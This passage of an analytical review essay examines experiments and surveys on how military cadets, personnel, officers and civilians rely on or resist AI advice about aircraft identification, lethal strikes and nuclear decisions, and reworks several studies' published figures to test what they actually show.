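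The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, even when the person had agreed with the AI from the start. They defined following advice as "switching" to it, which someone who already agrees can't do. This is an inference from the published counts. The preprint describes the analysis as covering AI advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are about twice as large as that would allow. There seems to be no journal version or public dataset that would settle the question.

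Roughly correcting for how often each group's first answer was wrong gives a different result. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, they were wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. They changed their answer in 29 of the 258 rounds (258 − 229), so they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The same calculation for the public gives 382 wrong first answers, 78 changes and a rejection rate of about 80%. On these numbers, the cadets were less averse to the algorithm than the public, as the third hypothesis predicted.

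That result is fragile, though, because the advice was right or wrong at random. If cadets happened to receive correct advice in 247 rounds instead of 258, their rejection rate would rise from about 51% to 68%. Lower accuracy in the timed rounds would also raise it. The published figures neither support nor refute the third hypothesis. Counting only the rounds in which the AI corrected a mistake would test it directly, and the researchers should already have the data to do this.

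### How the groups responded to testing, and what they think of AI

The cadets switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was still going on (4.6%), a statistically significant difference. The public's rates were nearly the same in the two cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%).

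These rates come from the preprint's text and are about half those in its summary tables (14% for cadets and 23% for the public). Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures, so the discrepancy probably does not affect the comparison, but it makes the exact percentages hard to interpret.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as "justified confidence", in which a person's expectations of a system match its real accuracy. West Point tries to teach this, and it is sensible to rely more on an adviser with a better test record. But in this experiment the advice was right half the time whether or not the adviser had been well tested. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not check. An officer who responded to a manufacturer's claims in the same way would have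 justified confidence only if those claims were accurate.

The two groups also had different opinions of AI. The researchers compared net agreement, the share of people who agree with a statement minus the share who disagree. Net agreement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans was −6.9% among cadets and +26.6% among the public. Cadets were more worried that AI is dangerous (36.2% against 16.2%) but much less inclined to call it sinister (−32.8% against +6.9%). They were also more enthusiastic about its benefits. These differences largely cancel out in the overall index of trust, where cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59.

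The cadets' doubts about accuracy could explain some of their reluctance to switch. The regression showed no link between the trust index and errors, but only one of the index's seven statements is about accuracy, and the others cover topics such as excitement and ethics. Testing the accuracy statement separately would be more informative.

### Whether training explains the gap

Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so training is only one of several possible explanations. The researchers could not randomise who went to West Point, so the comparison between the groups is observational, even though the data come from an experiment.

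Skill at the task is the most obvious alternative. The public group's practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Suppose that everyone believed the AI was right 70% of the time and that its errors were independent of theirs. When the AI disagreed with an average member of the public, it would be right with probability

(0.70 × 0.48) / (0.70 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52) = 68%.

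When it disagreed with an average cadet, it would be right with probability

(0.70 × 0.23) / (0.70 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.77) = 41%.

The member of the public should switch and the cadet should not, even though they believe the same thing about the AI. Cadets could therefore make fewer errors without knowing more about automation bias.

The gap hardly changes when the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Luck accounts for most of the variation in the scores, around four-fifths among the public and two-thirds among the cadets, so the adjustment removes only a small part of any real difference in skill. Every respondent also gave first answers in the ten real rounds, and the accuracy of those answers would be a better measure.

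Effort could also matter. The practice pictures were clear and had no time limit, so some members of the public may have scored 52% because they were not trying. When the AI was wrong, someone clicking at random would start with the right answer in half of the rounds and switch in half of those, so they would appear to follow the wrong advice 25% of the time. If the rest of the public made errors as rarely as cadets, about six in ten members of the public would have to click at random to produce the observed rate of 18%. That seems too many for carelessness to explain the whole gap, but a smaller number could explain part of it.

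The cadets were more cautious than the public with advice from both sources. They switched 5.6 percentage points less often for the AI and 5.0 points less often for the human analyst. Training specifically about AI should make people more careful with AI advice than with human advice, but nearly all of the cadets' extra caution applied to both. General military education in judgment could produce this pattern, and Kahn and colleagues mention training in high-consequence decisions alongside the AI curriculum. Greater skill or confidence could produce it just as easily.

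AI background had no detectable effect in the regression, which also gives no support to the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. This test is inconclusive because the index mixes formal learning with everyday use of search engines and translation sites, and there were so few errors.

Kahn and colleagues also cite the earlier claim that reliance on AI rises and then falls with AI background. They place the cadets further along the curve, where people are better calibrated. The regression from the nine-country survey does not fit this well. With the weights used in 2022, the cadets' average score would be about 0.39, close to the fitted curve's peak at 0.42, so the curve would predict slightly more switching among cadets than among the public. The simple averages from that survey, which peak at about 0.2, fit their interpretation better.

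The three years between the surveys also make the groups harder to compare. The public answered in 2022, and the cadets in May 2025, after large language models had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for treating the groups as comparable: identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first reason is sound for the identification task, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice could still change. The second concerns the average person, whereas the comparison group consisted of students and recent students, who have probably taken up AI faster than most. The third assumes what the comparison is meant to show. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' higher AI background reflects the greater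 availability of AI tools since 2022.

The researchers write that they cannot definitively prove the effect of training and that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of the paper. Horowitz was similarly cautious in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), saying that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". The article's headline goes further than either the preprint or Horowitz, since nobody measured the cadets before and after any training.

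Other evidence makes it plausible that training has an effect. In the simulator study with 144 students, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors by about a third. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue from case studies of Tesla's autopilot, airliners and air defence that organisations can reduce the bias through training, design and procedures. But the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire warning were already highly trained. Some forms of training probably help, but we cannot tell from the West Point comparison which ones, or by how much.

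West Point could find this out fairly easily by testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, or by giving an AI course to a random half of a class before the other half. Comparing cadets with American students surveyed in the same month would be even easier and would remove the differences in country and date.

### The claim to be first

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as "the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". This is hard to verify, because psychologists and engineers have studied how military operators use automated aids for decades, often under other names such as complacency. In a study published by the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) had already run a controlled experiment on whether people accept an AI agent's recommendations, though these concerned user interface settings rather than military targets.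 Self-described non-experts accepted the recommendations more often when the agent presented them differently each time. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of two experiments on AI targeting advice with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who showed algorithm aversion.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. The West Point study may be the first to compare future officers with civilians on the same task, using advice that was labelled as coming from an AI and was randomly right or wrong. The comparison is useful even if someone finds an older study of soldiers and automation.

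The preprint uses cadets as a proxy for officers, partly because the Army draws many of its senior leaders from West Point, but they were not yet officers and had more education in AI than most serving soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The preprint calls for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers later in their careers, any of whom may be more prone to automation bias.

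Real systems may also encourage more reliance than this one did. The respondents' adviser was right only half the time and gave a one-sentence identification. Although Defense One calls it a chatbot, it could not explain its answers or respond to questions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system get hundreds of identifications right has much more reason to stop checking than a cadet with a new adviser. Lack of time could make this worse. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already checked information that reaches them quickly.

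An army can also rely too much on AI without any individual being biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, so an officer who relies on it too much may just be following orders. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

The preprint ends by suggesting that education might also reduce the biases that affect leaders in a crisis. The study offers little evidence for that because, like the nine-country survey, it measures reliance on AI rather than escalation.

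## Soldiers and civilians receive AI advice on lethal strikes

The aircraft task did not require anyone to decide whether to shoot, but several other experiments ask people to approve or carry out simulated attacks. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence behind it came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. In a drone simulation, civilians abandoned their own judgment more than half the time when a robot's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Israeli experiments compared AI advice with human advice, while the drone simulation had no human adviser.

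### Israeli personnel decide whether to approve a strike

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) report two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They replicated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. Israeli intelligence sources cited by Fortune (2024) said that one such system, Lavender, scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants.

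Participants assessed proposed strikes that differed in how much collateral damage, or harm to civilians and their property, they would cause. The intelligence came from either the AI system or human officers. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project. When planning it, the researchers thought personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its mistakes.

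*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which personnel approved strikes more readily when human officers, rather than AI, recommended them, especially when collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed this difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and warns that a single study has clear limits.

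The sample is very large for a military experiment. But "military personnel", the abstract's term, could include anyone from a recent conscript to an officer who has approved real strikes, and the two might treat a targeting system quite differently. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post on the paper, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. These traits probably have more to do with attitudes to force than to AI. A person's approval of a strike is therefore weak evidence of trust in the system unless it is compared with approvals of the same strike based on human intelligence.

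### Whether the resistance was a mistake

Participants were wrong to approve strikes less often on AI intelligence only if they had good reason to think the system was as accurate as the officers. The scenario was invented, so the system and the officers had no track record beyond what the experimenters provided. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky mentions participants being told how accurate either was. If they were not told, they would have had to rely on what they already believed about real systems and officers. Someone who believed that officers make fewer mistakes would be right to give their intelligence more weight.

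Moral objections to a strike cannot explain the gap by themselves. A person who thinks a strike would kill too many civilians should reject it whoever supplied the intelligence, so approval should fall for both sources. But such objections could explain why the gap grew with collateral damage. Suppose that hitting a real target is worth *M*, and that the strike causes civilian harm *C* whether or not the intelligence is right, with both measured on the same scale. If *p* is the probability that the intelligence is right, the strike is worth approving only when

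*p* × *M* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *M*.

Suppose a soldier thinks the officers are right 85% of the time and the system 75%. If the civilian harm is a fifth of the value of the target, the intelligence needs to be only 20% likely to be right, and the soldier approves the strike on advice from either source. If the harm is four-fifths of the value, the threshold is 80%, and the soldier approves only on the officers' advice. The soldier's trust in the system is the same in both cases. Shereshevsky suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. That may be true, but a small, constant difference in trust would produce the same pattern.

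Some participants may also have cared about accountability. A soldier could believe the two sources are equally accurate and still want a human to answer for the intelligence before civilians die. Evidence about accuracy would not refute this view, because it concerns responsibility. An experiment could separate it from distrust by telling participants that both sources are right 80% of the time. If participants believed this and still preferred the officers, doubts about accuracy could not be the reason.

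The finding of no automation bias does not rule out excessive reliance on the AI system. Suppose that a careful reviewer would approve half of the proposed strikes, while participants approve 80% of the system's and 90% of the officers'. Participants would be relying on the system far too much, but a comparison between the two sources would show only that they preferred the officers. The result is therefore compatible with reports, which Shandler and colleagues mention, that operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. It does challenge the assumption, which Shereshevsky says legal and ethical scholars often make, that people defer to a targeting recommendation because it comes from AI.

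### What the explanations changed

Shandler and colleagues write in their abstract that "explainable AI" features, which show the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". Shereshevsky makes the slightly stronger claim that the gap disappeared. The two claims are compatible if a small gap remained that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

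The reader who commented on Schneier's post describes the second experiment as a repeat of the comparison between AI and human analysts, with three points of source data added to each scenario. If so, the effect of the explanations was measured by comparing the two experiments, and other differences between them, such as who took part or when, could have contributed. The added material seems to have been evidence about the target rather than an account of how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Participants who can see the evidence have less need to judge its source. Showing the evidence had a similar effect in Skitka's engine-fire scenarios, but it removed a bias towards the machine rather than against it.

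An explanation is useful if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones, and approval rates alone cannot show whether it does. For example, if 80 of 100 recommendations are sound and 20 are mistaken, explanations might raise approvals from 60 to 75 in two different ways.

| | Sound strikes approved (of 80) | Mistaken strikes approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
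| Explanation raises acceptance only | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Explanation improves judgment | 68 | 7 | 75 |

In the second row, people accept three-quarters of all recommendations, and three more mistaken strikes go ahead. In the third, the same number of approvals includes five fewer mistakes than before. To distinguish these two cases, the experimenters would have to include recommendations that contradicted the source data and report how often participants rejected them. Without that test, it is unclear whether closing the gap between AI and human intelligence is an improvement. Closing it could make decisions worse if the system were less accurate than the officers.

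### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people could not recheck the evidence. In their first experiment, 135 participants played a drone operator for 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with the symbol of a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

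Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed, half the time each, whether or not the participant was right. Participants answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and never told them whether an answer was correct.

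Participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed but only 1.2% of the time when it agreed, so they were not changing their minds at random. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Averaged over all 12 rounds, the robot's advice would have cut accuracy to about 63%.

These figures also show how well participants chose when to reverse. Let *a* be the share of right first answers that they abandoned after disagreement, and *b* the share of wrong first answers that they corrected. The robot disagreed at random, so first answers should have been about as accurate in those rounds as in the rest. Then

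0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538 (right final answers)

which gives *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.72. Participants gave up about half of their right answers and nearly three-quarters of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to make up for the poor advice. The West Point cadets in the aircraft task seem to have given up a much smaller share of their right answers.

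Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and given the robot's actual accuracy, it was. When the robot disagreed with participants, it was right only 28% of the time, so they should never have reversed their decisions. But participants could not know this, because the robot told them only that it could make mistakes and that its makers had programmed it to process imagery. Anyone who thought it was right more than 72% of the time had good reason to follow it, and participants were unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of 55.

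The rate of disagreement was only a weak clue to the robot's quality. Two observers who make independent errors can disagree half the time only if at least one of them is guessing. If the robot had been as accurate as the participants, they would have disagreed in about five of the 12 rounds instead of six. Few people would notice that difference, and those who did could not have been sure who was guessing.

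Participants who reversed their answers had little confidence in either one, averaging 48.9 before the robot answered and 48.4 after they adopted its answer. Those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed started out more confident, at 66, and lost about 9 points. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. Counting changed answers would miss this increase because the decisions stayed the same.

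The robot's advice also affected decisions about whether to kill. When the robot disagreed with a participant's first identification, 61.9% of these decisions went against that identification. Participants were more likely to reverse if they had first identified an enemy than if they had first identified a civilian, so they were easier to move away from a strike than towards one. If the regression is a standard logistic model, its coefficient of 0.75 means that the odds of reversing were about twice as high after a first answer of "enemy". If participants identified enemies and civilians about equally often at first, the random advice made their decisions less accurate but probably reduced the number of missiles they fired.

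Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted its competence and were not merely conforming. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had just deferred to the robot six times may have called it intelligent to justify doing so.

### Advice from robot and human teammates

The drone simulation had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people yielded because the advice came from a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Robots in the moral loop*, randomly assigning 62 US cadets on a military strategy course to a robot assistant (41 cadets) or a human one (21 cadets). For three months, both kinds of assistant gave the same support in a command-and-control simulation, gathering intelligence and validating targets.

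The cadets then faced a dilemma about a conventional war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. After they made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (49%) changed their choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human one (48%). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed once, 28 changed again, and 16 ended with their original choice.

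The two rates are almost identical, but with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also has no agreed right answer, so a change of mind is not evidence of relying too much on the assistant. No group reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked to think again. Still, many cadets moved towards an option that killed more civilians when a robot recommended it, which suggests that concern for civilians does not always make soldiers resist a machine's advice.

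### Cadets ignore labels on a gunsight

In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a more limited kind of assistance on 81 Australian cadets and trainee officers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each participant played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In the clips, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the participant could click to shoot. The rules of engagement allowed shooting only after "positive identification" of hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

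The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the briefing had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

The cadets' own judgment was often poor, though. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, cadets viewing the clearer footage made the right decision about 93% of the time when he had a rifle but only 29% of the time when he had a camera. In the less clear footage, the rates were 82% and 14%, so in both cases they shot most of the people carrying cameras. Heeding correct labels could have prevented many of these errors if the cadets mistook the camera for a weapon, but not if they recognised it and still thought the man was a threat.

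The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the clearer rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of correct labels is 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. The odds of a right decision with correct labels could therefore have been anywhere from about two-thirds to one and a half times the odds for the average clip.

### Why the studies point in different directions

The findings of the Israeli experiments and the drone simulation could both be true of the same people. Someone who followed an AI system in 58% of disagreements and a human analyst in 70% would be heavily deferential to AI by Holbrook and colleagues' measure, but averse to it by Shandler and colleagues' measure. The tasks also differed. Holbrook's participants gave an answer and then heard it contradicted, while the Israeli personnel assessed intelligence that someone else had supplied.

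Among the substantive explanations, uncertainty has the best support. Participants in the drone simulation could no longer see the symbol they had to identify, and those who were least sure of their memory were the most likely to defer to the AI. People in the nine-country aircraft study also switched their answers more often in the harder rounds. By contrast, the Israeli personnel had a file to assess, and the Australian cadets could watch the stranger.

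Expertise probably matters mostly because it helps people check advice. The Israeli personnel, the Australian cadets and the West Point cadets in the aircraft test all had military training, and none deferred heavily to AI. The cadets with robot assistants were also trained, but about half of them changed their choice. Their dilemma was about values, so knowing how to identify a target would not have helped them resolve it. How much expertise matters remains uncertain because no study has given soldiers and civilians the same decision about a lethal strike.

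The robot's physical presence does not explain the difference. Holbrook and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a life-sized robot in the room or an animated one on a screen, and found no difference in how often people reversed their decisions. In their second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one, and reversed their decisions in most disagreements with either. Conversation may still matter, because a line of text in a targeting interface is probably easier to ignore than the robot in the first experiment. Both versions of that robot answered participants aloud with remarks such as "I don't agree", accompanied by gestures and facial expressions.

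High stakes do not reliably make people reject AI advice either, since participants in the drone simulation followed the robot despite the reminder about children. But the studies differed in what the AI recommended. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether to approve strikes, so caution about killing and distrust of the system both made them more likely to refuse. The robot sometimes recommended killing and sometimes restraint, and participants deferred to it more readily when it recommended restraint. An Israeli experiment in which the system also advised against some strikes would show whether personnel distrust its advice in general or only when it recommends force.

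### From approvals to the number of strikes

These experiments measure both reliance on AI advice and the use of force, but only for single strikes in a war or mission already under way, and participants do not have to consider how an adversary will respond. The results are therefore better evidence of how violently a force might fight than of whether a government would escalate a crisis.

Resistance to AI advice on single strikes would not necessarily reduce violence. Shereshevsky argues that the greater danger is the number of lawful targets such systems can find. Armed forces often refrain from attacking everything the law allows, partly because they cannot find or reach every target, and a faster supply of targets weakens that restraint. In his example, a human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. A commander who approved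 90% of the human-identified targets would order 90 strikes, while one who approved only 10% of the AI system's targets would order 1,825, about 20 times as many. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says that only further research can show whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems.

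## What officers and officials say they trust and what they use

The senior officers and officials who advise leaders in a crisis are much harder to recruit than cadets or members of the public, and most of the evidence about them comes from questionnaires. American officers say they want AI that is accurate, supervised and regulated, and nearly all the national security professionals in a recent survey want humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The best evidence of behaviour comes from a forecasting experiment in which national security professionals gave algorithmic advice too little weight. The questionnaires are of little use for predicting whether these professionals would do the same in a crisis.

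### War college officers rate AI systems

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from these students, most of whom were between 36 and 55. *Trust but Verify*, his Modern War Institute article on the survey, reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers. He calls this a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for the whole military.

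In the experiment, which Lushenko (2026) describes in *AI, trust, and the war room*, officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an adversary of similar strength. They then read a profile of the technology with nine features, each of which varied at random:

- its platform (ground, air or space);
- its purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection, relaying communications or protection;
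- its precision (moderate, substantial or maximum);
- its autonomy (manual, shared between human and machine, or full);
- the number of civilian casualties it causes, starting at 0–2;
- the number of US soldiers it saves, also starting at 0–2;
- its contribution to the mission (low, medium or high);
- its regulation (none, American or international);
- another country that uses it (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

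Officers rated their trust in the technology for each of nine profiles, from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 3 becomes 0.5 and each step is worth 0.25. He also showed the officers the same scenario before and after the nine profiles, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

### How the experiment isolates one feature

The two profiles below are an invented example that uses features from the study.

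| Feature | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | air | air |
| Purpose | strikes | strikes |
| Precision | **moderate** | **maximum** |
| Autonomy | shared | shared |
| Civilian casualties | 20–22 | 20–22 |
| Soldiers saved | 20–22 | 20–22 |
| Contribution to mission | medium | medium |
| Regulation | none | none |
| Also used by | France | France |

If many officers rated each profile, the difference between the average ratings would be the effect of precision for this system. But the features combine into thousands of profiles, so a matched pair like this would hardly ever appear in a sample of 100 officers.

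Randomisation solves the problem because the computer chose each feature independently. Profiles with maximum precision therefore had, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and regulation as profiles with moderate precision, so Lushenko could compare all the ratings in the two groups. Trust averaged 0.70 with maximum precision and 0.59 with moderate precision, so moving from moderate to maximum raised it by 0.11. This is an average over every combination of the other features, and the gap between profiles A and B could be larger or smaller. For example, precision may matter more for strikes than for relaying communications. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

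These effects are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. A rise of 0.11 could mean that 44% of officers moved up one step on the five-point scale, or that 11% moved from strong distrust to strong trust.

### Which features raised or lowered trust

| Change in the profile | Effect on trust | p-value | Average trust after the change (95% confidence interval) |
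|---|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | < 0.001 | 0.47 (0.43–0.50) |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | < 0.001 | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | < 0.001 | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | < 0.01 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | < 0.05 | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) |
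| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 | < 0.10 | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) |
| High contribution to mission instead of medium | +0.05 | < 0.05 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |

Civilian casualties affected trust almost three times as much as precision did. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the system carried out strikes. The platform made no detectable difference, and neither did the other country using the technology. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident if an adversary had the same system, and one pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures.

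The main effects are too large to be accidents of sampling, but some of the smaller ones could be. The design allows more than 20 comparisons, and Lushenko counts a result as significant at the 10% level, so about two would pass by chance even if no feature mattered. The doubtful results include the effect of protection and the finding that officers who endorsed congressional approval for AI trusted it more (0.14), both significant only at the 10% level. The officers already held their opinions about congressional approval, and Lushenko did not assign them at random, so the second finding cannot show that a vote in Congress would raise trust.

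Lushenko emphasises international regulation. Officers did want some regulation, but they rated systems under American regulation (0.66) nearly the same as those under international regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

He also concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale except the one for the most civilian casualties. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5. The experiment is good evidence of what raises or lowers officers' trust in a system, but it does not show that their trust in AI is low.

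Some profiles made no sense, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties, but their ratings count as much as any others. Lushenko argues that odd combinations reproduce the uncertainty of military planning. This defence is weak because planners are unsure which of several plausible outcomes will occur, and it is not plausible that a communications relay would kill civilians.

A more serious problem is that Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions and crisis escalation, but the officers rated a technology for use in a war that had already begun. The technology gave them no advice, and they did not decide whether to fight. In his Modern War Institute article, he describes the same ratings as trust in machines "on the battlefield". He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees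 could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

The officers also knew the results of using each system when they rated it, whereas a leader weighing an AI recommendation does not know how many civilians will die if the government follows it. Casualties had the largest effect on the ratings, which may therefore partly measure approval of a result rather than willingness to rely on a system before the result is known.

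### Supporting a technology without trusting it

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment that Lushenko ran at the two colleges in the same month, which did distinguish battlefield decisions from strategic ones. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four varied whether the AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised it, while the fifth specified neither. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

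Trust was lowest for AI that makes strategic decisions under machine supervision, 18.8% lower than in the fifth group, and support fell by almost as much. Trust was 10.5% lower than in the fifth group when AI helped with strategic decisions and a human kept control, which is the closest case to an AI adviser in a crisis. Both drops in average trust were statistically significant, but only the larger one remained significant when Lushenko estimated the change in the probability of trust.

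Officers supported having a machine supervise tactical operations significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls such operations "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs and the humans carry out its orders. He suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences. In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he attributes the gap to a belief among military leaders that the technology is "game-changing".

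Pressure from above may explain some of the gap, but an officer could also have good reasons to support a technology without trusting it. Suppose that existing defences stop half of incoming drones, and the maker of a new system promises that it will stop 90%. An officer who expects it to stop 70% does not trust it to perform as promised, but should still want the army to buy it. Support depends on how the system compares with the alternatives, while trust, as Lushenko defines it, depends on whether the system does what people expect of it. To find out how much of the gap comes from pressure, a researcher could tell some officers, chosen at random, that their commanders favour the system, and tell others that their commanders have doubts about it.

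The two experiments also produced different results on rivalry. In the five-scenario experiment, officers who thought that other countries' use of AI compels the United States to adopt it trusted the technology more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the technology did not change their trust. The conjoint result is better evidence of cause and effect because Lushenko assigned the rival at random. In the five-scenario experiment, the officers who felt that pressure to adopt AI may already have been more impressed by it.

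Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the research to future officers in *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (2024). Lushenko cites this survey as evidence that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In the podcast, he says cadets "can be trained to trust and support" minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. Only an experiment with training could show that training changes cadets' attitudes, because a survey records what they think at the time.

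Lushenko also gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps in November 2023. They trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. He interprets this as a generational difference, but cadets also have less experience of command and less responsibility for mistakes. They may become more demanding as they rise through the ranks. Sparrow warns against deferring to people who grew up with digital technology, since familiarity can make them less critical of it. Adam Henschke, another philosopher, points out that the level of trust matters less than whether it is warranted. These surveys can't show whether it is, because the systems in them were imaginary.

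### Officials want humans to decide on nuclear use

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a group with more civilian officials, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The researchers invited 350 people, found through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included former under secretaries, National Security Council staff and retired generals.

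The sample leans towards people interested in AI. About 85% work on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overrepresented people who consider AI an important policy issue. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. Respondents were offered $150 to take part, which may have drawn in some people with less interest in the subject.

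Asked about possible limits on military AI, 96% of respondents agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Fewer wanted to ban autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states (70%) or lethal action without human authorisation (56%).

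The 96% figure probably isn't due only to who was sampled, because the principle has wide support. In July 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. However, respondents' support for the principle is little evidence of how much they would rely on AI. The rule they support would allow a president to believe an AI warning of incoming missiles without question and order a strike, because a human would still have made the decision.

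When asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 73% of respondents chose intelligence analysis and early warning, which supply the kind of information a decision on nuclear use would depend on. If the same people answered both questions, at least 69% (96 + 73 − 100) want AI to help with intelligence and warning but want a human to decide on nuclear use. These views are consistent, but together they make it more important to know how leaders treat an AI's assessment.

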